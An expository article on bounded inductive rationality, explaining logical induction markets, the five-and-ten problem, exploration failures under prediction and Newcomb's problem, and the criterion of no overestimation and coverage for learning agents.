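# Choosing by auction among hypotheses: bounded inductive rationality and Newcomb's problem

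## Choosing without knowing every logical consequence

Bounded inductive rationality is a theory of how an agent with limited computing power can learn to make good decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer developed it in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) for an agent that faces a series of decisions and sees only the rewards of the options it chooses. The agent uses a collection of computer programs, called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and estimates the reward for taking it. In their construction, the hypotheses bid play money for control of the agent's choice. The highest bidder picks the action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps overestimating its rewards runs out of money and loses its influence. The theory was partly inspired by logical induction, a method for putting prices on mathematical statements that Garrabrant,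 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented in *Logical Induction* (2016).

The theory is also relevant to philosophers' long debate over Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes based on that prediction. The theory replaces ordinary reasoning about probabilities with an auction because ordinary reasoning assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

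### Logical omniscience

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is Bayesian decision theory. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a numerical value to each outcome, then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The rules of probability give every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that follows the theory knows everything that follows logically from what it already accepts. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* describes it as psychologically unrealistic and technically hard to avoid.

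Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the two main Bayesian arguments for the assumption. According to the Dutch book argument, a person whose degrees of belief break the rules will accept a series of bets that together lose money in every possible case. According to the accuracy argument, for any degrees of belief that break the rules, some alternative set is closer to the truth in every possible case. Both arguments depend on which cases count as possible. Pettigrew follows a 1967 suggestion by the philosopher Ian Hacking and counts every case that the person has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. A student who has just learned truth tables can then be unsure of an unfamiliar tautology without being irrational. This approach allows logical ignorance, but it gives a bounded agent little help in choosing its degrees of belief.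 If the agent has not ruled out any value of some remote digit of pi, coherence alone allows it any degree of belief about that digit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 1 or 0. The digit is a mathematical fact, so a logically omniscient agent is already certain of it. Bayesian decision theory can only advise an agent to calculate the digit, then take the bet if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. In practice, nobody can calculate it. If, as seems likely, no feasible method guesses such remote digits better than chance, the bet is worth about 0.5 and a sensible agent takes the 0.6. The standard theory does not lead to this conclusion, though most people find it obvious.

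The statistician Leonard Savage, who did as much as anyone to build the theory, noticed this problem in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. More ordinary decisions, such as planning a long delivery route, choosing a chess move or judging whether a cipher is safe, also depend on mathematical facts that the person deciding may have no practical way to establish.

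With enough time, a computer could find any single digit of pi, but no computer could decide the truth of every arithmetical statement, however long it ran. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no program computes such probabilities. Mercier and colleagues also try a weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth. It allows probabilities that arithmetic can define, but they are still not computable.

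### When the world contains the agent's own program

Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty, because the value of an option can depend on what the agent itself is going to do. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks a₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

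Suppose an agent must choose between a₀, which is worth 1/2, and a₁, which is worth 1 if the agent's program outputs a₀ and 0 if it outputs a₁. No deterministic agent can know every logical truth and always take the option it knows to be worth more. The output of its program is itself a logical fact, so such an agent would know it. If the output is a₀, the agent knows that a₁ is worth 1 and takes a₁, which is a contradiction. If the output is a₁, the agent knows that a₁ is worth 0 and takes a₀, which is also a contradiction.

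There is nothing incoherent about the offer itself. A referee could run any given program, see which option it picks and pay out accordingly. A program that always returns a₀ earns 1/2, and one that returns a₁ earns 0, so from outside it is plain which program does better. The contradiction comes from asking the agent to compare the option it takes with the supposed value of the option it leaves. The 1 that a₁ offers is real only as long as the agent does not take a₁. (An agent of the kind that Oesterheld and colleagues propose settles on the sure 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.)

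*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related problem in a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code knows which bill it will take, so it gives probability 0 to taking the other. To work out what would happen if it took the other bill, it has to divide the probability of taking that bill and getting a given outcome by the probability of taking that bill, which is zero divided by zero.

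Replacing probabilities with proofs can make matters worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for a proof about what each choice would pay. It takes the five dollars if it finds a proof that five pays more, and takes the ten otherwise. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the sentence had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if one can prove that a sentence is true if provable, then the sentence is provable. Given a long enough search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up logical omniscience does not by itself solve the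 problem, since an agent with less than perfect knowledge can still hold absurd beliefs about the acts it never performs.

Oesterheld and colleagues concede that the Simplified Adversarial Offer is artificial, but ordinary games have the same features. Each player is part of the other's environment, each tries to predict what the other will do, and one of them may profit from proving the other wrong.

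### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known problem of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box and an opaque one. It may take only the opaque box, which decision theorists call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. A reliable predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. In Nozick's version the transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the transparent box hold 0.1 and the opaque box 0.9 or nothing:

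| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 0.9 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, so it weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whichever way the agent chooses, a one-boxer has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A two-boxer gets 0.1 for certain and has a 10 per cent chance of another 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.19. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor is right more than 5/9 of the time.

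A causal decision theorist judges an act only by the outcomes it causes. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice cannot change it. Let p be the probability, before the agent takes its own choice into account, that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth 0.9p and two-boxing 0.9p + 0.1. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 more whatever p is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

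One-boxers point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer would have done even better by taking both boxes. Some hold to this even when the predictor never errs. Causal theorists can also grant that it would be wise, before any prediction, to become the sort of person who one-boxes, while insisting that the act itself is a mistake.

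*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right three times in four. At least one box always holds money, so the buyer must think that one of them is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. By causal reasoning that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. But the box he buys is full only one time in four, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist buys neither box. A defender of causal decision theory might reply that a good enough reasoner is impossible to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that anyone with the source code of a deterministic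 program can predict it perfectly. The Simplified Adversarial Offer is derived from this case, but it has only one box and replaces the seller's prediction with an exact run of the program.

### One choice and one reward per round

Oesterheld and colleagues ask how a bounded agent should choose in an endless sequence of decision problems, DP₁, DP₂ and so on, rather than in a single isolated problem. Each problem is a finite set of options, described in a language that can express both a sure payment and a bet on a digit of pi. In round t the agent picks one option from DPₜ and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The next problem may depend on the agent's earlier choices. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld compares this to a person who finds five boxes on the table every day, each with a description, picks one, and learns only what was in it.

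The setting defines no reward for the options that the agent does not choose. In the usual mathematical theory of repeated choice, that of "multi-armed bandits", every option has a reward in every round, whether or not anyone collects it. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, that assumption would include the reward of 1 that nobody can ever collect. In Newcomb's problem, it would settle the philosophers' dispute by assumption. A one-boxer who has just received 0.9 would have received 1.0 from both boxes if the prediction is held fixed, and probably 0.1 if the prediction varies with the act. The paper's theory does not need to pick either number, because it leaves the reward for the untaken option undefined.

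The agent is also myopic, meaning it considers only the present round's reward. Oesterheld's example on AXRP is a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards of the next thousand days. A myopic agent takes the box. This is a large simplification for an agent that has to make plans, but it separates the question of what to choose now from the question of how to weigh the future.

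Oesterheld and colleagues say flatly that there can be no theory of how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or of the right odds on an unproved conjecture. The digit bet illustrates part of the reason. For a single digit, either the trivial program that prints 1 or the one that prints 0 must be right. Both are instantaneous, so that one answer can't be called too hard to compute. The claim that no fast program beats chance makes sense only for an unending series of digits, and an agent can find this out only over such a series.

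Bounded optimality, an older proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors, sets a higher standard. An agent meets it only by running the best program that its machine can run. Finding that program is generally hard, and Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the designer who looks for it may run into the same paradoxes as the agent.

They therefore ask only for good behaviour in the limit. An agent that keeps meeting the choice between 0.6 and a fresh remote digit may start by betting on the digits, but it has to learn to take the 0.6. Even then, it must occasionally act on advice that has served it badly, in case the earlier failures were bad luck. It can't test the advice otherwise. Oesterheld notes on AXRP that someone can check a forecaster's predictions while ignoring them, but a person who ignores the advice to exercise more will never learn whether it was good.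 The share of rounds in which the agent chooses badly therefore shrinks towards zero, though the number of such rounds may grow forever. This guarantee doesn't limit how badly the agent does in its first million rounds.

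## Logical induction and why choosing by its prices fails

Logical induction gives a bounded agent a principled way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it cannot calculate. It treats the agent's beliefs as market prices, and counts them as reasonable if nobody with limited computing power could make unlimited profits by trading against them. But an agent that chooses the act with the highest expected reward according to these prices can keep choosing wrongly forever, even between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

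### Prices for mathematical sentences

The market has a share for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Each share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent names a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 0.7.

In *Logical Induction*, a program called a deductive process gradually releases established sentences. The set for day n, Dₙ, is finite and grows from day to day. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to assign good prices to sentences long before the process releases them.

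The traders are programs too. A trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and its output is an order to buy some shares and sell others. The order can depend on every price up to and including that day's. A trader can therefore profit from inconsistent prices without any mathematical knowledge. If a share in a sentence costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is certain to pay $1.

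The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy shares of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell them at any other price, and the market could never settle. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

On any given day, most shares will not have paid out yet, so the definition of exploitation needs a way to value them. It uses "worlds", which are assignments of true or false to all sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but the sentences released so far do not rule them out. They resemble the cases that Hacking counted as possible because a person had not yet excluded them.

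Let Tᵢ be the trader's net trade on day i, cash included, and let W(T) be the value of a holding T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its plausible losses stay within a fixed limit and its plausible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

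Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day t, the trader has never risked more than t times 50 cents, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. Another trader buys ten shares and sells them at a profit, then a hundred, then a thousand, and so on. It may make money every time, but the amount it could plausibly lose keeps growing, so it does not exploit the market.

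A trader can even profit from sentences that are never settled. Say the process proves "X or Y" but never proves either one alone. A trader that bought ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents has spent $5, and its shares are worth at least $10 in every world that remains plausible.

Non-exploitability is a weaker requirement than the Dutch book argument's, which rules out every losing set of bets, however hard it is to find. A logical inductor only has to withstand betting strategies that a program can compute in a reasonable time, and it can lose any finite amount to them. For example, it would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day.

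### How the algorithm sets the prices

*Logical Induction*'s central theorem is that computable markets of this kind exist, and its proof is an algorithm that builds one.

The algorithm goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding one to the market each day. Some traders could lose unlimited amounts, so the algorithm limits losses with budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It then merges all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of the k-th trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink so fast that the merged trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, since it would collect a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain and lose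 at most $2 on everything else.

Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of a rule that raises the price of whatever the merged trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the limits of $0 and $1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the merged trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the merged trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days. The merged trader therefore fails to exploit the market, and so does every trader on the list.

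Any ordering of the list produces a logical inductor, although the traders near the top start with far more weight than those lower down.

This algorithm is too slow to use in practice, and no computable function gives the time it takes for the price of a given theorem to come close to $1. If there were such a function, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do.

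### What the prices get right

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, one could write down a trader that exploited the market.

Suppose a program takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Let the n-th sentence be the claim that its output on input n is one of those three numbers. Each sentence is true and quick to write, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program. Suppose the price of the n-th sentence on day n kept dropping below 99 cents. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence, collect a dollar and start again. It would never have more than a dollar at risk, and its gains would grow without limit. The price of the n-th sentence on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the proof comes millions of days later.

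Similar reasoning covers the digits of pi. Let the n-th sentence say that a certain binary digit of pi is 1, where the digit's position grows so quickly with n that nobody can calculate the digit in time. Suppose half of these digits are 1s, and no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. The price of the n-th sentence on day n then tends to 50 cents. If it kept falling to 45 cents, a trader could buy at that price, wait until each digit was known before buying again, and make 5 cents a share on average. An agent that trusted these prices would turn down the bet on a remote digit and take the certain 0.6.

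A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can express sentences about them, such as "on day n, the price of X is between 60 and 70 cents". For any efficiently computable series of such sentences, the market's prices on day n approach $1 for the true ones and zero for the false ones as n grows, except when the price of X is almost exactly at the edge of the range.

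Logical induction works even for sentences about their own prices. One example is the series of sentences "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price converges to 80 cents, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. To such a trader, the sentences look just like a series of events that each have an 80 per cent chance of happening.

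To choose between acts, an agent also needs conditional probabilities. The probability of X given Y is the market price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y. These conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory obtained by adding Y to the axioms. This result is reassuring when Y is consistent with the original axioms, but it is of little use when they refute Y.

*Logical Induction* illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, anything can be derived from its falsity. A logical inductor's price for "the theorem is false" goes to zero, and the paper offers no guarantee that prices conditional on that sentence are reasonable along the way. It lists this as an open problem and notes that it matters for decisions. A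 deterministic agent that compares three acts will take only one, so the statement that it takes either of the others is logically false.

### The five-and-ten problem

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, showed in 2017 how badly this can turn out. Every day an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the number on the bill it takes, and let its reward be U = A/10, which is 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. The agent has a logical inductor, and from the day's prices it calculates two numbers:

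- E(U | A = 5), the reward to expect given that it takes the five.
- E(U | A = 10), the reward to expect given that it takes the ten.

It takes the five if the first number is higher and the ten otherwise. With some logical inductors, it keeps taking the five forever, although one would expect it to learn to take the ten.

We can build such an inductor by running an algorithm like the one above, but with a single trader starting with most of the wealth. This trader spends its money keeping E(U | A = 5) near 0.5, which is correct, and E(U | A = 10) near 0, which is absurd. Since 0.5 is higher, the agent takes the five.

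The trader never pays for its absurd opinion, because it holds that opinion through conditional bets. Suppose that "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents, and "the agent takes the ten and gets a reward above 0.5" costs 0.2 cents. The probability of a reward above 0.5, given that the agent takes the ten, is then 0.2/2, or 10 per cent. To bet that even this is too high, the trader sells one share of the longer sentence for 0.2 cents and spends the 0.2 cents on a tenth of a share of the shorter one. If the agent takes the ten, the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold, gets back only 10 cents, and loses 90 cents. If the agent takes the five, both sentences are false, both holdings are worth nothing, and the bet is void. Since the agent always takes the five, the trader has all its money back the next day and can place the same bets again. (If the market takes longer than a day to settle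 a bet, the trader can do the same thing on a more widely spaced series of days.)

Other traders may price the ten correctly and take the other side of these bets, but their bets are void as well, so they never earn the money they would need to outweigh the rich trader. The wrong price doesn't violate non-exploitability, because nobody can make unlimited gains from it as long as the agent never takes the ten. The market's self-knowledge doesn't help either, since the market correctly predicts that the agent will take the five.

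Demski and Garrabrant's proof-searching program failed in a similar way, since it too never put its conclusion about the ten to the test.

This market satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, so we can't prove from the definition alone that the agent will learn to take the ten. The example depends on a rich trader with a strange obsession, and an ordinary logical inductor might do better. But the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse in detail, so researchers tend to study the worst case.

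Giving enough money to traders who bet on every act, so that the price of "the agent takes the ten" never falls below, say, 1 cent, does not work either. A higher price for that sentence does not make the agent take the ten, and the rich trader's bets remain void until it does.

### Exploring each act with a small probability

The natural repair is to make the agent try each option occasionally. Let ε be a small number, such as 0.01. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" is below ε, the agent takes the ten. If the price of "the agent takes the five" is below ε, it takes the five. Otherwise it compares the two expected rewards as before.

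This agent does not need to randomise. As long as it favours the five, it takes the ten on exactly the days when the price of "the agent takes the ten" is below 1 cent. That sentence therefore behaves like the one about its own price, with a threshold of 1 cent instead of 80. Its price settles very close to 1 cent, and the agent takes the ten on about one day in a hundred, though no efficient trader can predict which days. On those days the bets about the ten take effect and the rich trader has to pay. Eventually the trader can no longer hold down E(U | A = 10), which rises towards 1, and the agent switches to the ten in all but about 1 per cent of rounds.

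The drawback of this repair is that an agent that makes many different decisions will sometimes face a disastrous act, and the rule makes it take such acts with probability ε.

A deeper problem would remain even if exploring were harmless. When the rule forces the agent to take an act, the circumstances can differ from those in which the agent takes the same act because it looks best. The computation may take a different length of time and, more importantly, other parties may find the act harder to predict. If the reward depends on a prediction, the agent's experiments can then mislead it.

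Garrabrant's second example has the reward

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where P(A = 5) is the market's own price, that day, for "the agent takes the five". The agent gets a little for the bill it takes and a great deal more for being expected to take the five. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, with the ten in the role of both boxes, except that the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does. With ε at 0.01, the rewards are as follows:

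| | Agent usually takes the five, P(A = 5) = 0.99 | Agent usually takes the ten, P(A = 5) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| On a day when it takes the five | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| On a day when it takes the ten | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent at first usually takes the five and earns 0.104. On the rare days when it explores, it takes the ten and earns 0.109. It learns that the ten earns more and begins to take it regularly. The price of "the agent takes the five" then falls, and the agent ends up earning 0.011 on a typical day, about a tenth of what it earned before. Exploring doesn't lead it back to the five, because taking the five earns only 0.006 while that price is low.

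On any given day, the price is a fixed number that the agent can look up. The market cannot predict which days are for exploring, so the price is the same on those days as on the others. The experiments therefore correctly show that taking the ten pays 0.005 more when the market hasn't predicted it. The mistake is using this result to decide what to do regularly, because the market will come to predict a regular choice. In effect, the agent reasons like a causal decision theorist, holding the prediction fixed and taking the extra money.

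The same agent would do well against a much stronger predictor that could run its program and foresee the exploring days. It would earn 0.105 whenever it took the five and 0.010 whenever it took the ten, so it would learn to take the five. Exploration therefore leads to different choices in what looks like the same problem, depending on whether the predictor can foresee the exploring days.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Even if the two start by cooperating, the agent's exploratory defections come as a surprise and pay well, so it learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too. (Garrabrant also described a second obstacle, which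 is that an agent of this kind cannot choose as it would have wanted to before it learned some mathematical fact.)

### Proofs, inputs and the order of the traders

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat pointed out that the original five-and-ten problem can be solved without exploring by placing two further requirements on the market. Each day's prices must obey the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and every sentence already proved must cost $1. In this problem, "if the agent takes the ten, its reward is 1" follows directly from the definition of the reward, so it soon costs $1. "The agent takes the ten and its reward is not 1" must then cost $0. As long as "the agent takes the ten" costs more than $0, E(U | A = 10) must therefore be 1, however much money the obsessive trader has.

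This works because the agent can prove what the ten would pay. Logical induction is meant for cases where the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalise from experience. If the ten came with a bet on a computation too long to run, the market could price it only from similar cases, and an agent that never took the ten would have no such cases to learn from. Eisenstat offered the solution mainly as an illustration and thought that the harder cases would need new ideas.

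Another approach changes what the traders predict. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen gives each trader a possible act as an input ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor). Every day the algorithm runs the market once for each act the agent could take. It gives the traders "the agent takes the five" as input, collects their orders and computes a set of prices, then does the same for the ten. The agent calculates each act's expected reward from the prices for that act and takes the act with the higher expected reward. The algorithm then scores the traders on the orders they gave for the act the agent took.

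With this design, the agent no longer has to divide by the price of an act it will almost certainly not take. The prices for the acts it does take also form a logical inductor, even against traders that know those acts in advance. But orders for the other acts are never scored. A trader can perfectly predict the payoff of taking the five, bet that taking the ten pays nothing, and lose no money. Benson-Tilsen presents the design as a natural baseline and concedes that it probably has this fault.

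A more recent view, from 2026, is that the five-and-ten agent is not making a mistake. The algorithm lists its traders in an arbitrary order, and those at the top have the most influence. With one order the agent ends up taking the five, and with another the ten, though both markets are logical inductors. On this view, the order amounts to a built-in preference. The agent that takes the five strongly prefers it, and the formula U = A/10 describes its preferences poorly. A designer who wants it to take the ten can reorder the traders.

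Non-exploitability doesn't fix the order of the traders, and that order can decide how the agent behaves. Calling the result a preference is less convincing, because someone who simply liked five-dollar bills could still expect a reward of 1 for taking the ten, whereas this agent's prices wrongly put that reward near zero. The advice to rearrange the traders is also hard to follow, because the designer would have to know beforehand which traders are wrong about acts the agent will never try. An agent that has to learn what its options are worth is useful mainly when nobody knows their worth in advance.

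The agent can correct such an opinion only by acting against it, and random experiments can give the wrong answer when someone is trying to predict the agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer therefore let the hypotheses determine what the agent tests. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep taking the actions it recommends until the results have discredited it. They call this requirement coverage.

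## The rationality criterion: promises, tests and guaranteed rewards

Besides coverage, Oesterheld and colleagues require no overestimation, which means that in the long run the agent's estimates of its rewards must not, on average, exceed the rewards it receives. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. An agent that always expects 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always expects 1 satisfies coverage because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. To satisfy both, the agent has to expect as much as the best promise it has failed to discredit, and then receive that much.

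### Estimates, promises and records

In each round t, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will receive as a number eₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and attaches a promise pₜ, also between 0 and 1, which is a forecast of the reward for taking that option. A hypothesis can abstain by promising 0, which can never exceed the agent's estimate.

The criterion is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all computable ones, all neural networks with three layers or all programs of up to eight megabytes. Most of the results below use the efficiently computable hypotheses, whose running time in round t is at most a fixed multiple of some function g(t). The class plays the role of a Bayesian agent's prior. It contains every idea about how to act that the agent is willing to consider, most of which will be worthless.

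The agent does not overestimate if, for every ε > 0, the average

((e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (eₙ − rₙ)) / n

eventually falls below ε and stays there. The average may also settle below zero, in which case the agent keeps getting more than it expected.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if pₜ > eₜ, and the agent then rejects the hypothesis in that round. To justify its rejections the agent needs trials. A test set M for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record after n rounds is

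R(n) = the sum of rₜ − pₜ over all rounds t in M up to round n.

The record rises when an option pays more than the hypothesis promised and falls when it pays less.

Let B be the set of rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent covers the hypothesis if B is finite, or if the record falls without bound along B, meaning that for every number K, R(n) is below −K for all but finitely many n in B. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a class of hypotheses is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class.

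In an invented example, an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or bet on a distant digit of pi, with a new digit each round. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises a reward of 0.8.

| Round | Agent takes | Estimate | Reward | Promise | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bet (test) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | The bet (test) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | The sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
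| 4 | The bet (test) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 5 | The sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The agent rejects the hypothesis in rounds 3 and 5. Over the five rounds, its estimates exceed its rewards by 1.4, or 0.28 per round, which would be far too much if it continued. Suppose the agent then tests the hypothesis only in rounds 8, 16, 32 and so on. If the digits behave like coin flips, each test lowers the record by 0.3 on average. After a million rounds, the agent has made 20 tests, the record is about −6, and the average overestimation is about 0.000006. The record falls without bound while the average overestimation goes to zero, so the agent can satisfy both requirements by testing less and less often but never stopping.

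The criterion imposes no requirement concerning a hypothesis that outpromises the agent only finitely often. For example, suppose the options are a guaranteed 1/3 and a guaranteed 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends the 1/3 and accurately promises a reward of 1/3. An agent that takes the 2/3 and expects a reward of 2/3 never has to test this hypothesis.

### The repeated bet on digits of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues use a repeated version of the digit bet to show what each requirement contributes. In round t the agent can take a sure payment xₜ or bet on binary digit number 2ᵗ of pi. A sensible agent that cannot predict the digits would bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and take the sure payment when it is above. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, always taking the sure payment earns 0.5 on average, and so does always betting. Betting when xₜ is 0.3 and taking the sure payment when it is 0.7 earns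 (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 on average.

The no-overestimation requirement alone does not restrict the agent's choices. The agent could meet it by betting every time and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, since its estimates and rewards would both average 1/2. It could also meet it by taking every sure payment and giving the previous round's payment as its estimate.

The agent must also cover the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is exactly 0 on every test set. Since this record never falls without bound, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate must be at least xₜ in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of the xₜ, which is 0.5 in the example. An agent that takes every sure payment meets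 both conditions so far.

The last step uses a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 1/2 − ε, for a small ε such as 0.01. Suppose the agent chooses when to test it independently of the digits. Each test then yields 1/2 on average, which is ε more than the promise, so the record grows without bound if the agent keeps testing forever. If the agent stops testing, the record stays where it is. Either way, the record does not fall without bound, so the agent can again reject the hypothesis only finitely often. If the agent covers such hypotheses for arbitrarily small ε, its estimates must be at least 1/2 in the limit.

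Together, these requirements raise the agent's estimate to the larger of xₜ and 1/2, and its average reward must not fall below its average estimate. In the example, it must earn 0.6 on average. An agent that cannot predict the digits can do that only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it bets when the sure payment is 0.3 and takes the payment when it is 0.7.

The margin ε is necessary because, without it, coverage would permit infinitely many rejections of a perfectly accurate hypothesis. If a hypothesis promised exactly 1/2 on each of an endless series of fair flips, every test would move its record up or down by 1/2, and the record would eventually fall below every negative number. The agent could choose to reject the hypothesis only when its record hit a new low, and the record at those rejections would fall without bound.

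The derivation also shows that an estimate isn't always the agent's best forecast. If the sure payment is always 0.6, the agent has to estimate at least 0.6 in almost every round, including the rounds in which it retries the bet, which pays only 0.5 on average. These rounds are rare, so the excess disappears from the average and the agent still satisfies the criterion.

### Why hypotheses have to make promises

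A simpler theory would not use estimates or promises. According to what psychologists call the law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in situations where it brought satisfaction, and less likely to repeat it where it brought discomfort. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which train programs by reward, use some version of this principle. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, the same situation may never come up twice, so the principle would have to apply to policies, which are rules that pick an option in every situation. The agent would try several policies and increasingly follow the one that earned the highest average reward.

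This fails when the agent tries different policies on problems of different difficulty. Suppose every option is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy always picks the highest number. A rival policy picks the lowest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the highest number otherwise. Some rounds are rich, with the options 0.6 and 0.9, and others are poor, with the options 0.2 and 0.4. The highest-number policy earns 0.9 in a rich round and the rival earns 0.6, while both earn 0.4 in a poor round. But if the agent happens to try the highest-number policy in poor rounds and the rival in rich ones, it sees averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and comes to prefer the rival.

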